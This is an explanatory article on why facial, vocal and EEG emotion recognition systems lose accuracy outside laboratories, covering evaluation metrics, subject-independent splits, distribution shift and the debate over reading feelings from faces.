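# Why emotion recognition is less accurate in natural settings than in laboratories

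## What emotion recognition systems measure and how they are scored

An emotion recognition system is a trained model that assigns an emotion label or score to a recording of a person, most often of the face or voice and sometimes of bodily signals such as brain waves. Researchers have worked on emotion recognition for several decades, and developers now want to use it in education, health care, cars and robots.

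Emotion recognition systems often do well on material from a laboratory or studio and much worse on material from ordinary life. EmoNet, an openly available system for faces, is a typical case. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested it on 80 studio photographs of children posing an expression, and it labelled 96.3% of them correctly. On 1,192 more varied portraits of children aged two to eight, some with open mouths, it labelled 63.4% correctly. Hallmen and colleagues also tested EmoNet and four similar systems on video clips of children's unposed reactions. The five systems labelled between 30% and 42% of the clips correctly, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34.2%.

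All five systems were trained almost entirely on pictures of adults, so some of the loss of accuracy may come from the children's age. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because EmoNet made almost no mistakes on the studio photographs, which also showed children. How bad a figure like 63.4% is depends on what the system outputs and how researchers test and score it.

### What a system outputs

The most familiar output is an expression category, one label from a fixed list. EmoNet's list has eight entries: neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and contempt. The ABAW (Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild) competitions, a series of contests on uncontrolled video, use the same list with "other" in place of contempt. *From Affect to Complex Behavior* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2026), which describes the tenth edition, explains that the categories are mutually exclusive,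 so each video frame gets exactly one. A face that is both amused and embarrassed still gets a single label, which may be "other". The paper counts about 1.5 million frames by category. "Other" is the largest group at 34%, followed by neutral at 31%, and the six classic emotions make up the rest.

Valence and arousal describe emotion with two numbers instead of a list of emotion words. Valence is how positive or negative a state is, and arousal is how active or passive it is. Both usually run from -1 to 1. Contentment has positive valence and low arousal, while panic has negative valence and high arousal. The two numbers can track a feeling as it builds and fades better than a list of eight words can. But fear and anger have similar scores, since both combine negative valence with high arousal, even though they call for very different responses. For ABAW, four experts rated nearly three million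 frames from 594 videos on both scales, so the "correct" values are observers' judgements.

Action units (AUs) are numbered components of visible facial movement, defined in the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. In AU12, the lip corner puller, the zygomatic major muscle pulls the corners of the lips, as in a smile. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* describes AU6 as a contraction of the outer part of the muscle around the eye, which raises the cheek. AU26 is a jaw drop. Interpreting these movements as emotions is a separate step. Coders commonly take AU6 together with AU12 as a sign of happiness, and AU26 together with raised brows and upper eyelids as a sign of surprise. Several AUs can occur at once, so an AU detector labels each one as present or absent in every frame. The ABAW challenge covers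 twelve AUs.

Action units can also help explain why a category system fails. On the varied portraits, the five systems that Hallmen and colleagues tested labelled 69% of closed-mouth faces correctly but only 46% of open-mouth faces. About 65% of the open-mouth errors were faces labelled as surprise. The systems chose that label more often when the jaw drop (AU26) was stronger. On average, 7% of the systems output "surprise" for the third of photographs with the weakest AU26, compared with 51% for the third with the strongest. The researchers suspect that the systems' adult training pictures rarely showed an open jaw except in surprised faces. The AU26 measurements came from software rather than human coders, but a second AU detector gave almost the same correlation (0.49 against 0.50).

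### How researchers train and test a system

Developers usually build a face system from a neural network that has already learned a related task, such as locating landmarks on a face. They then fine-tune it, training it further on face images labelled with emotions. According to *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), such models can reach 96.8% accuracy, but the training favours extreme, prototypical expressions that people rarely make in real life.

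Developers divide their recordings into a training set, used to adjust the model's weights, a validation set, used to choose settings, and a test set, used to measure its performance. For valence and arousal, the ABAW organisers put 356 videos in the training set, 76 in the validation set and 162 in the test set. They keep the test labels to themselves and allow each team five submissions. Without this limit, a team could score hundreds of versions on the test set and keep the best, which would in effect be training on it.

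Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, re-ran three published systems that infer emotion from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. All three pick their best round of training by its score on the test data. When the researchers shuffled the training labels so that there was nothing to learn, the systems still scored between 55% and 62% on a two-way task where guessing gives 50%.

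The training and test data also have to contain different people, which is called a subject-independent split. Otherwise, a system can recognise the person instead of the emotion. This is most obvious when one person in a dataset is mostly happy and another mostly angry, because identity then predicts the label. In many speech collections every actor records every emotion, so identity alone doesn't predict the label. But a system can still learn how each actor sounds when angry, which is of little use with a stranger.

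In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured how much accuracy speech emotion recognition models lose when tested on unseen speakers. They trained seven model configurations from five published papers in two ways, once with the same speakers in the training and test data and once with different speakers. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower on unseen speakers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.43% to 49.55% on EARS, a dataset with 107 speakers. Another's fell from 88.12% to 25.00% on SAVEE, which has four speakers and seven emotions, so random guessing would score 14.3%.

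Speaker recognition probably does not account for all of this. Several of the original papers made altered copies of each clip, with shifted pitch or added noise, before splitting the data, so near-duplicates of training clips ended up in the test set. Baah-Mensah and Owusu reproduced that practice in the shared-speaker runs and removed it in the others. A model trained without such copies, built on the pretrained speech network wav2vec2, lost 6.9, 14.0 and 25.7 points on three collections when the training and test sets no longer shared speakers. These losses are cleaner estimates of how much familiarity with the speakers raises the score, at least for that model.

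Testing a system on unseen people is sometimes not enough to show that it recognizes emotion. In many EEG studies, participants watch film clips that the researchers have each given one emotion label in advance. A system can then find the right label by identifying the clip, whoever is watching. When Xu and Plataniotis held out clips as well as people, the scores of the three systems fell by between 2 and 44 points, after a correction for the shuffled-label effect. The true drop may be larger, because part of each system had already processed every clip in an earlier stage of training.

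All of these tests stay inside one dataset or one kind of recording. A cross-dataset test scores the system on a dataset that played no part in its training. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect frustration in acted dialogue, then tested it unchanged on real follow-up calls between patients and an automated clinical voice agent. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of frustrated turns that the classifier flags and the share of other turns that it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier scored 77.4% on acted dialogue held back from training and 68.0% on the patient calls. Line quality is unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers had already reduced the acted recordings to telephone quality.

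The gap was smaller after a second round of training on different divisions of the acted speech, with scores of 78.0% on held-back acted speech and 74.0% on the calls. But the score fell to 62.8% on 24 further calls from the same service. A classifier that received only the number of words in each turn reached 57.3% across all 30 calls. The 24 calls differed from the first six in more than difficulty, since they had a single annotator and a more natural mix of frustrated and calm turns. Even so, the 78.0% on acted speech was a very poor guide to how small the margin over word-counting would be.

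### Scores for labels: precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Accuracy, the share of cases that a system labels correctly, is the easiest score to understand, but it means little unless the test set is known. Researchers often cite an accuracy of 75% for EmoNet on AffectNet, the large collection of face images on which it was trained. That figure comes from a cleaned subset of 2,733 images, with an extra step in which the system also processes a mirrored copy of each image. Hallmen and colleagues measured 59.4% on the full validation set of 4,000 images without the extra step.

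Accuracy also rewards a system for ignoring whatever is rare. Suppose a smile detector processes 1,000 frames, of which 100 contain a smile. If it outputs "no smile" every time, its accuracy is 90%. Precision and recall expose this, because they count only the cases that involve a smile. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real smiles that it finds. If TP is the number of smiles found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of smiles missed, then:

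precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 frames show a smile and a detector flags 120 frames, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, so a detector that flags almost nothing gets a low F1, as does one that flags everything when smiles are rare. A detector that never flags a smile has a recall of zero, and its F1 is counted as zero.

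Where there are several categories, researchers compute F1 for each one and take the plain average:

macro F1 = (sum of the F1 scores of all categories) / (number of categories)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so every category counts equally, however few cases it has. The ABAW organisers use it to score expressions over eight categories, and they average F1 over twelve action units in the same way. A system that always output "other" on the frames they counted would have an accuracy of 34% but a macro F1 of about 0.06. The choice of score can also change how systems rank. On 533 photographs of children and adolescents, Hallmen and colleagues found that EmotiEffLib had the best accuracy, 69.0% against 67.5% for LibreFace, but LibreFace had a clearly better macro F1, 0.56 against 0.47.

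F1 depends on a decision threshold. Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1 for each frame, and someone has to choose the value above which the output counts as a "yes". The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice and measures how well the scores order the cases:

AUC = probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case

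The smile example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one smiling and one unsmiling frame. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the smiling frame has the higher score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every smiling frame scores higher than every unsmiling one.

The two scores can differ widely for the same detector. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, trained AU detectors on BP4D+, a large facial video dataset, and scored them with the threshold fixed at 0.5. For AU24, the lip pressor, one network had an AUC of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.21. For AU12, which is present in more than half of the frames, the same network had an AUC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.89. AU24 is present in only a few percent of the frames, and a low base rate lowers F1 far more than AUC. The network ranks frames quite well for AU24, but most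 of its yes-or-no decisions about AU24 would be of little use at that threshold.

Hinduja and colleagues also tested how much scores depend on the choice of subject-independent split. They repeatedly divided the people in BP4D+ into three groups at random, trained on two groups and tested on the third. Although nothing else changed, the F1 of a typical action unit varied by ±0.065. The published methods they compare on this dataset range only from 0.627 to 0.668 in average F1. An average over many action units should vary less than the score of a single one, so this comparison may somewhat exaggerate the doubt about the differences between methods. Still, a gain of one or two hundredths on a single split is weak evidence that a new method is better.

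### Scores for valence and arousal: CCC

Valence and arousal are numbers, so they need a different kind of score. The ordinary correlation coefficient, r, measures whether predictions rise and fall with the labels. It does not register a system whose values are all 0.3 too high, or half as large as they should be. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) does:

CCC = 2 × r × sx × sy / (sx² + sy² + (difference of means)²)

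Here sx is the standard deviation of the labels, sy is the standard deviation of the predictions, and the difference of means is the gap between the average label and the average prediction. The result lies between -1 and 1.

Suppose a system's predictions correlate well with the labels (r = 0.8) but vary half as much (sx = 0.4 for the labels, sy = 0.2 for the predictions) and are 0.2 too high on average. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is then (2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.128 / 0.24, or about 0.53. Correcting only the offset would raise it to 0.64, and correcting only the spread would raise it to 0.71. With both corrected, the CCC equals r, 0.8, and can rise further only if the predictions follow the labels more closely. A system that outputs the same value for every frame scores 0, even if that value is exactly the average of the labels. The CCC therefore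 gives low scores to systems whose predictions stay near the middle of the scale.

The ABAW score for this task is the average of the CCC for valence and the CCC for arousal. Kollias and colleagues call sx and sy variances, but the formula works only if they are standard deviations. Using the example's variances, 0.16 and 0.04, as sx and sy would give a CCC of 0.15.

EmoNet outputs valence and arousal as well as emotion categories. In an audit by Hallmen and colleagues, its valence CCC was 0.68 on AffectNet, the kind of material it was trained on, but 0.21 on ABAW's uncontrolled video of adults and 0.22 on video of children. The change of setting therefore lowered the valence score, and the children's age had no visible further effect.

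## How laboratory and natural settings differ

A system can lose most of its score between two datasets even when neither comes from a laboratory. EmoNet's valence score was far lower on ABAW's videos, which were recorded outside controlled conditions, than on AffectNet's photographs, which come from the internet.

Laboratory and natural settings differ in five ways that often occur together: how the emotion arises, how good the recording is, what the person is doing and with whom, which people and moments researchers select, and who labels the emotions. A dataset can be natural in one of these respects and artificial in the rest.

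### The five differences

Researchers argue most about how the emotion arises. An expression is posed when someone performs it on request, induced when it is a reaction to a stimulus a researcher chose, and spontaneous when it arises without the researcher's intervention. In BU-4DFE, a posed collection, a psychologist told each of the 78 participants to build up the six basic emotions gradually, one after another, according to *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*.

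Many researchers use "spontaneous" for everything that isn't posed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *BP4D-Spontaneous*, define it as facial actions "that are not deliberately posed". Kim, Bian and Krumhuber (2025), in *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, apply the word to recordings of people who watch films, smell something unpleasant or play a game for the experiment. These reactions are induced, because a researcher set up the situations that provoked them. Kim and colleagues note that some databases leave out anger or fear, probably because these are hard to provoke in a laboratory. Induced expressions are also less tidy than posed ones. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which over 75% of unposed expressions of the six basic emotions departed from the prototype.

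Recording quality covers the camera, the light, the angle and anything that hides the face. Participants in BP4D-Spontaneous (BP4D) sat about 1.3 metres from three cameras on a tripod, with a lamp on each side. Webcam recordings from people's homes vary much more. In HUME-Vidmimic2, a webcam collection that ABAW uses, Hallmen, Oswald and colleagues expected two or three standard frame rates but found values from 25 to 1,000 frames per second (*Unimodal Multi-Task Fusion for Emotional Mimicry Intensity Prediction*, 2024). Bad lighting and covered faces also made face detection fail. Their model's predictions had a correlation with the labels of 0.013 using only faces and 0.386 using only sound. Poor pictures may not be the whole reason for this difference, since the sound also contained words.

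Researchers can vary head angle separately from other aspects of recording quality. For a contest on action units, *FERA 2017* (Valstar, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues, 2017) used three-dimensional models of the participants' faces to render every recording from nine angles, with the head turned or tilted by up to 40 degrees. The person, expression and labels are the same in all nine versions, so differences in a system's score between versions come from the angle.

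Zhang and colleagues point out that genuine emotion is difficult to elicit in a very constrained setting, while an unconstrained one can introduce substantial error into the recordings. This trade-off is one reason the five differences so often change together.

What a person is doing affects their face and voice, whatever the emotion. Talking opens the mouth, and driving keeps the eyes on the road. *Inter-Stance* (2026) lists datasets of two people interacting, in activities that include students working together remotely, people discussing politics or negotiating a tenancy, and actors playing scenes. The presence of other people also matters. *The Indian Spontaneous Expression Database for Emotion Recognition* (2015) notes that people may mask their expressions in front of an experimenter, so no experimenter was present when its participants' emotions were provoked. In BP4D, by contrast,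 a professional actor and director told the participants jokes and later insulted them.

Researchers also choose whom to record and which moments to keep. The 41 participants in BP4D were 18 to 29 years old and came from university departments of psychology, computer science and engineering. Kim and colleagues found that the 25 databases also favoured young adults and included few old people. Each BP4D task lasted one to four minutes. Zhang and colleagues kept the most expressive part, and coders labelled action units mainly in the 20 seconds with the most facial expression. A system that uses such segments is trained on few faces without expression, while a camera in a classroom or a car probably records little else for long stretches. Internet video is also selective, because people tend to upload what they think is worth watching.

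Labels can come from the stimulus, the person in the recording, observers or trained coders. According to Kim and colleagues, databases commonly take the label from the stimulus, so a reaction to an amusing scene may be labeled amusement even if the person felt surprise or disgust. Trained coders can also apply different rules to different recordings. Valstar and colleagues report that coders of the original BP4D recordings marked an action unit as present from level A, the faintest intensity on the coding scale, while coders of the newer recordings required at least level B. A very faint smile therefore counts as AU12 in the older recordings but not in the newer ones.

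### Hard cases

Several common kinds of material are neither simply natural nor simply artificial.

| Material | How the emotion arises | Recording | Activity and company | Selection | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film clips | Posed by actors | Varied light and angles, professional cameras | Whatever the script requires | Film-makers, then dataset makers | Usually observers |
| YouTube videos (Aff-Wild2) | Mixed and often unknown | Varied | Varied | Uploaders, then dataset makers | Experts who watch the video |
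| Webcam imitation (HUME-Vidmimic2) | Posed on request | Uneven, home webcams | Copying a video | 557 recruited participants | Participants' own ratings |
| Laboratory reactions (BP4D) | Induced | Uniform | Set tasks with an experimenter | Young adults, most expressive moments | Action unit coders, with self-reports |
| Driving simulator (PPB-Emo) | Induced with video clips | Controlled | Driving without real danger | 40 recruited participants | Self-reports |

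Film clips share some of the recording conditions of ordinary life. The light changes, people turn their heads, and the background is cluttered. But the actors perform the emotions on request, and they want an audience to recognise them. A system that scores well on film clips has coped with varied recording conditions, but its score is weak evidence that it can recognise unposed emotion. IEMOCAP is a set of recordings of ten actors. *Inter-Stance* describes IEMOCAP as containing scripted and improvised scenes with motion capture of the face and hands, so the emotions are still acted, but the recording conditions are those of a studio.

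Praveen, Alam and Charton (2025), in *United we stand, Divided we fall*, describe the Aff-Wild2 videos as collected from YouTube and "all captured in-the-wild". The phrase describes how the videos were recorded, not whether the expressions in them were spontaneous. A single online video can contain a posed grimace, a fright set up by a friend and an unplanned laugh. The expert raters do not separate these cases, because they judge how positive and how active the person appears.

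HUME-Vidmimic2 is the most confusing case. Kollias and colleagues, some of whom work at Hume AI, the company the dataset is named after, write that it was "collected in naturalistic settings". The rooms and webcams fit that description, but the participants' task was to copy a person expressing a particular emotion in a short video, which makes the expressions posed. Copying a joyful face can also produce some joy, however. Hallmen, Oswald and colleagues describe the participants' scores as the intensity of the resulting emotional experience, whereas Kollias and colleagues describe them as ratings of the mimicry. Under the first description, the imitation was also a way of inducing emotion.

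BP4D is nearly the opposite. A siren startled the participants, they held a hand in ice water, and the experimenter berated them. Reactions to such treatment can be real and strong, although the situations were artificial. Researchers also can't be sure of eliciting the emotion they aim for. *Head movements and postures as pain behavior* reports that the insults very often made participants embarrassed as well as angry.

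Datasets can be natural in some ways and artificial in others, so they cannot all be ranked on a single scale. BP4D is more natural than HUME-Vidmimic2 in how the emotion arises, but less natural in how it was recorded. Driving simulators combine a realistic activity with an emotion that is usually unrelated to driving. In PPB-Emo, for example, video clips evoked the participants' emotions.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

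The effect of the five differences in data sources on a system's score depends on how they change the statistics of the data. If x is the recording the system receives and y is its label, then p(x) is how often each kind of recording occurs, p(y) is how often each label occurs (its base rate), and p(y|x) is how likely each label is for a given recording. During training, the system in effect learns an estimate of p(y|x).

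Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the name "dataset shift" for any difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of x and y. Distribution shift is another name for the same thing. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes, while p(y|x) stays the same.
- Base-rate shift: p(y) changes, while p(x|y), the mix of recordings within each label, stays the same.
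- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes, while p(x) stays the same.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives these definitions but calls base-rate shift "label shift", and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it "prior probability shift".

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the definitions to cause and effect. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the recording determines the label, and base-rate shift for problems in which the label determines the recording, as a disease determines its symptoms. Emotion recognition can be either kind of problem. If the label is what the person felt, it determines the recording because the feeling shaped the face, but if the label is an observer's judgement, the recording determines it.

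The nine head angles of the 2017 contest illustrate covariate shift. Tilted faces are new to a system trained only on frontal ones, but the tilt does not change the correct labels. However, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual versions of concept shift are ill-defined when some recordings occur in only one of the two settings. For example, if no laboratory recording resembles a face lit only by a laptop screen, nobody can check whether such a face would have the same label in the laboratory as at home.

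### What a lower base rate does to F1

Suppose a detector finds 80% of smiles (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 10% of the frames without one (its false-positive rate). The same detector, with the same threshold, processes two sets of 1,000 frames, one in which half the frames show a smile and one in which 5% do.

| | 500 smiles in 1,000 frames | 50 smiles in 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles found | 400 | 40 |
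| Smiles missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| AUC of the yes-or-no output | 0.85 | 0.85 |

F1 halves because of the false alarms. The second set has 19 frames without a smile for every frame with one, so a 10% false-positive rate produces 1.9 false alarms per smile instead of 0.1. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives a general formula. With b for the base rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, it is:

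F1 = 2 / (2 + (FPR × (1 − b) / b + 1 − recall) / recall)

AUC stays the same because it compares one random frame from each group, regardless of group size. A detector with a graded score would have an AUC other than 0.85, but it would also be the same in both sets.

Either score can mislead when reported alone. In *Facing Imbalanced Data*, Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre (2013) tested simulated classifiers and three large databases. They found that skewed data lowered F1 but did not affect the AUC, which could mask poor performance. In the example, 95 of the 135 alarms in the second set are false, even though the AUC is 0.85. They recommend reporting scores corrected for the skew alongside the ordinary ones.

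The lower F1 doesn't mean the detector is worse, either. A detector that flagged every frame would have an F1 of 0.67 in the first set and 0.10 in the second, so 0.84 is a modest improvement on that baseline and 0.43 is a large one. *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection* (2020) reports the same problem in real systems, finding that the F1 scores of two neural networks closely followed how often each action unit occurred, as did those of a control that marked every unit as present.

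Laboratory datasets often fix the base rates of emotions by design. BU-4DFE contains almost the same number of videos for each of six emotions, so about one in six shows fear. In Aff-Wild2's expression challenge, fear accounts for about 1.3% of the labelled frames. A fear detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have an F1 of 0.70 at BU-4DFE's base rate and 0.17 at Aff-Wild2's, even if light, head angle and subtle expressions caused no additional errors.

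Base rates also depend on whether researchers count videos or frames. For another ABAW challenge, 300 people across Canada recorded answers to questions meant to elicit ambivalence or hesitancy. In the training data that Kollias and colleagues describe, 49% of the videos contain ambivalence or hesitancy, but only 15% of the frames do. The same recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of 0.84 for videos and 0.68 for frames.

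Base rates can differ even between parts of the same dataset. Hallmen, Oswald and colleagues found that, depending on the emotion, 55% to 90% of the training labels in HUME-Vidmimic2 were close to zero, compared with 34% to 52% in the validation set. Both sets used the same task and type of camera but different people.

### The same smile at a joke and at a reprimand

An office camera might film an employee smiling twice, once in amusement at a colleague's joke and once out of politeness when a manager's reprimand embarrasses her. People do smile for both reasons, as *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* points out. If the two pictures are identical, a system that must label her feelings from the picture alone will give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong at least once, even with a better camera.

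This is concept shift, in which the same recording has a different correct label. It is easy to confuse with base-rate shift, because amusement is also rarer at reprimands, which makes any smile there less likely to mean amusement. An example with made-up numbers shows the difference.

Suppose that 180 of 1,000 people are amused after a joke and all of them smile in this way. If 20 of the other 820 produce the same smile, 90% of the people smiling are amused. After reprimands, only 20 of 1,000 people are amused. If they all smile and everyone else smiles as rarely as before, there are about 24 other smiles, and 46% of the people smiling are amused. The fall from 90% to 46% is due entirely to the lower base rate of amusement. If embarrassed people also smile to smooth things over, so that 200 people smile after reprimands, the smile is as common as it was after jokes, but only 10% of the people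 smiling are amused. This further fall happens because the link between smiling and amusement has changed.

Someone who knows the new base rate can correct for it by adjusting the system's scores or threshold, but concept shift requires either new labels from the new setting or more information in x. If the system also received the words spoken just before the smile, the two recordings would no longer be identical, and the system could learn to treat them differently. Many systems discard that information. For example, the ABAW organisers' baseline for valence and arousal receives a cropped face image, 112 pixels square.

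The choice of label matters just as much. An action unit detector would be right to report AU12 at both the joke and the reprimand. Observers who see only the cropped face would presumably also give both smiles the same label. Concept shift appears in this example because the label refers to something that isn't in the picture.

In the BP4D dataset, the same 41 people sat in front of the same cameras for the joke and for the insults. If a system were trained only on the joke recordings and tested on the insult recordings, the faces and lighting would be the same, but many of the associations it had learned between expression and feeling could be wrong.

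### Which differences cause which shifts

| Difference | Main shift | Other shifts it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| How the emotion arises | Covariate: unposed expressions are less prototypical | Base rate: researchers decide how often each emotion occurs. Concept: a smile on request is "happy" by instruction |
| Recording quality | Covariate: dark, tilted or covered faces | Base rate: observers may miss faint expressions in poor pictures |
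| Activity and company | Concept: a smile at a reprimand | Covariate: mouths move in speech. Base rate: some situations amuse people more than others |
| People and moments selected | Base rate: expressive segments contain more of every expression | Covariate: few old faces |
| Who labels them | Concept: the same movement gets a different label | Base rate: stricter coding finds fewer cases |

The 2017 contest illustrates the last row of the table. The coders raised the threshold from level A to level B, which produced a concept shift because the same faint movements were now labelled absent instead of present. The average base rate of the action units was also lower in the newer recordings, at 26.2% against 35.4% in the older ones, and the stricter rule probably contributed to this base-rate shift.

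Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift that researchers had tackled. They set aside cases in which p(x) and p(y|x) both change, because these seemed rarer and, in 2012, impossible to solve. Such cases are not rare in emotion recognition. When a system moves from a laboratory to a car, the lighting, activities, people and usually the labels all change at once.

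A drop in score between two datasets seldom shows what caused it, because the datasets usually differ in several ways. When EmoNet's score falls on ABAW's videos, for example, the material has changed from photographs to video frames, and the raters and the moments shown have changed too. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by keeping some conditions the same. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* uses posed faces from BU-4DFE and induced ones from a collection called UT-Dallas. Both show frontal heads at close range, in adequate light, from a static camera at 25 frames per second. The people and the image resolution still differ, but the main difference is how the emotion arose. Rendering one recording from several angles isolates the effect of viewing angle, and having one team of coders label both datasets by the same rule removes the difference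 in labelling.

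## Felt, shown and perceived emotion as the correct answer

Three different labels could be correct for the employee who smiles politely while her manager reprimands her. She feels embarrassed, her face shows a smile (AU12), and a colleague who saw only a photograph of the smile would probably call her happy. A recognition system learns whichever kind of label its developers put into the training data, and its score measures how well it reproduces that kind.

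Psychologists have often confused the three as well. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, distinguish research on how feelings show in the face, research on how well observers detect those feelings, and research on what observers see in a face regardless of what the person felt. A photograph of someone posing anger suits only the last kind, because the poser isn't angry. Researchers have often treated the share of expected answers on such photographs as accuracy, but it measures agreement about what the pose looks like. EmoNet's 96.3% on studio photographs of children is such a score, because it is the share of photographs on which the system named the emotion the child was performing.

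### How researchers obtain each label

Researchers usually label a felt emotion by asking the person who felt it. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed people short videos, filmed their faces by webcam, and had them choose from 34 emotion words and rate the intensity of each chosen word from 1 to 100. Self-report is the only label that comes from someone with access to the feeling. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) describe its weaknesses in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. People have to translate an experience into words, some cannot do so (alexithymia), and a person can have an emotion without being aware of it.

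Trained coders record the expression shown by marking action units, without judging what the person feels. The work needs specialists. Cowen and colleagues trained an action unit detector on 467,566 photographs, but had certified coders mark only 1,500 images.

Labels of perceived emotion come from observers, who either pick a category or trace valence and arousal while a recording plays. *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2018) used Aff-Wild, the YouTube collection that preceded Aff-Wild2. Annotators moved a joystick while they watched each video. Six of them then went through all the videos again and corrected their traces. Two other people chose the two to four traces that seemed to describe each video best, and the mean of those became the label.

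The annotation procedure can affect the labels. For SEWA, a collection of webcam recordings of people watching advertisements and then discussing them, the researchers hired five annotators from the same culture as the people recorded. *SEWA DB* (2019) reports that the annotators traced valence, arousal and liking in separate passes so that they would not be overloaded. In *AffectNet* (2017), annotators placed each photograph as a point on a plane of valence and arousal, and the software warned them if the point lay outside the region for the emotion category they had already chosen. They could overrule the warning, but it must have made the two kinds of label agree more often.

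### Labels that cost nothing

A laboratory can often skip all of this. In BU-4DFE, every participant performed the same six emotions on request, so the instruction supplied the label for each video. When researchers induce emotion with a film, the emotion the film is meant to evoke can serve as the label.

Dawel and colleagues object that the film label wrongly assumes everyone reacts to a film in the same way. Cowen and colleagues used faces to predict what people reported feeling, and found that about 70% of the variation in those reports that faces could explain was specific to the individual. The film is therefore a poor label for many individual viewers, even though it is a fair one for the average viewer.

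In natural settings nobody gives an instruction or chooses the stimulus, so even this rough label is missing. Researchers can ask people what they feel, for example with prompts during the day, but they cannot ask a stranger in an online video, so they have to pay observers to judge the emotion instead. In SEWA, five people trace valence and arousal separately, so together they must watch each segment ten times. Cowen and colleagues collected 649,894 ratings of their 45,231 filmed reactions, two for each segment of about two seconds.

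A system trained on posed faces and tested on internet video encounters a concept shift, because the training labels are the emotions people were instructed to show, while the test labels are the average opinions of a few observers.

### From a face to a feeling

Some developers go further and present a system's output as what the person feels. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft, whose Emotion API promised to detect eight emotions that it described as universally communicated by particular facial expressions. That step from face to feeling rests on three premises. Feelings must reliably produce characteristic expressions, the expressions must be specific to those feelings, and both links must hold across people and situations. Barrett and colleagues call the step a reverse inference and write it as a conditional probability, which Bayes' rule expands:

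p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl)

The first premise concerns p(scowl | anger). The second concerns p(scowl), which rises when people scowl for reasons other than anger. The third is that values measured in one group or place also apply in another.

Feelings produce their characteristic expressions more often than chance would predict, but not often. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was 0.13 when researchers had coded the complete predicted expression with the Facial Action Coding System, and 0.23 when partial expressions and other coding methods were included. The intensities of the reported feeling and the predicted expression had an average correlation of 0.30. The link was strongest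 for disgust and weakest for surprise.

*Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment that used the scene in *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Only one of the 14 viewers who reported only disgust showed the predicted face, and none of the 11 who reported surprise did. Both viewers who reported only fear showed it, but two people are a very small sample. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo winners in which 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile, the combination of AU6 and AU12 that many psychologists take as the sign of real happiness. Whether winners were interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy they reported being.

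Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analysis. They point out that its effects are up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of meta-analytic effects in social and personality psychology. They also argue that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out relevant evidence, including studies that compare a person with themselves and studies of amusement, and that including it would have made the effects larger.

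Both sides can be right about the numbers because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions influence faces, but it means that the intensity of a feeling accounts for only 9% of the variation in the intensity of the expression, which is far too little for reading one person's feeling from one face. Including the omitted studies might raise the correlation, but it would have to rise a great deal to make such readings reliable. Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that a few evolved emotions each have their own expression, also explain missing expressions by display rules, the social norms that lead people to hide or soften what they feel. Display rules could reconcile the theory with the missing expressions, but a recognition system still cannot detect a scowl that someone has suppressed.

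There is less evidence on whether the expressions are specific to the feelings. Most studies in the meta-analysis do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall figure, but they do give examples. People can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they are unhappy, and they often smile that way to signal affiliation or submission. In one experiment, participants smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one.

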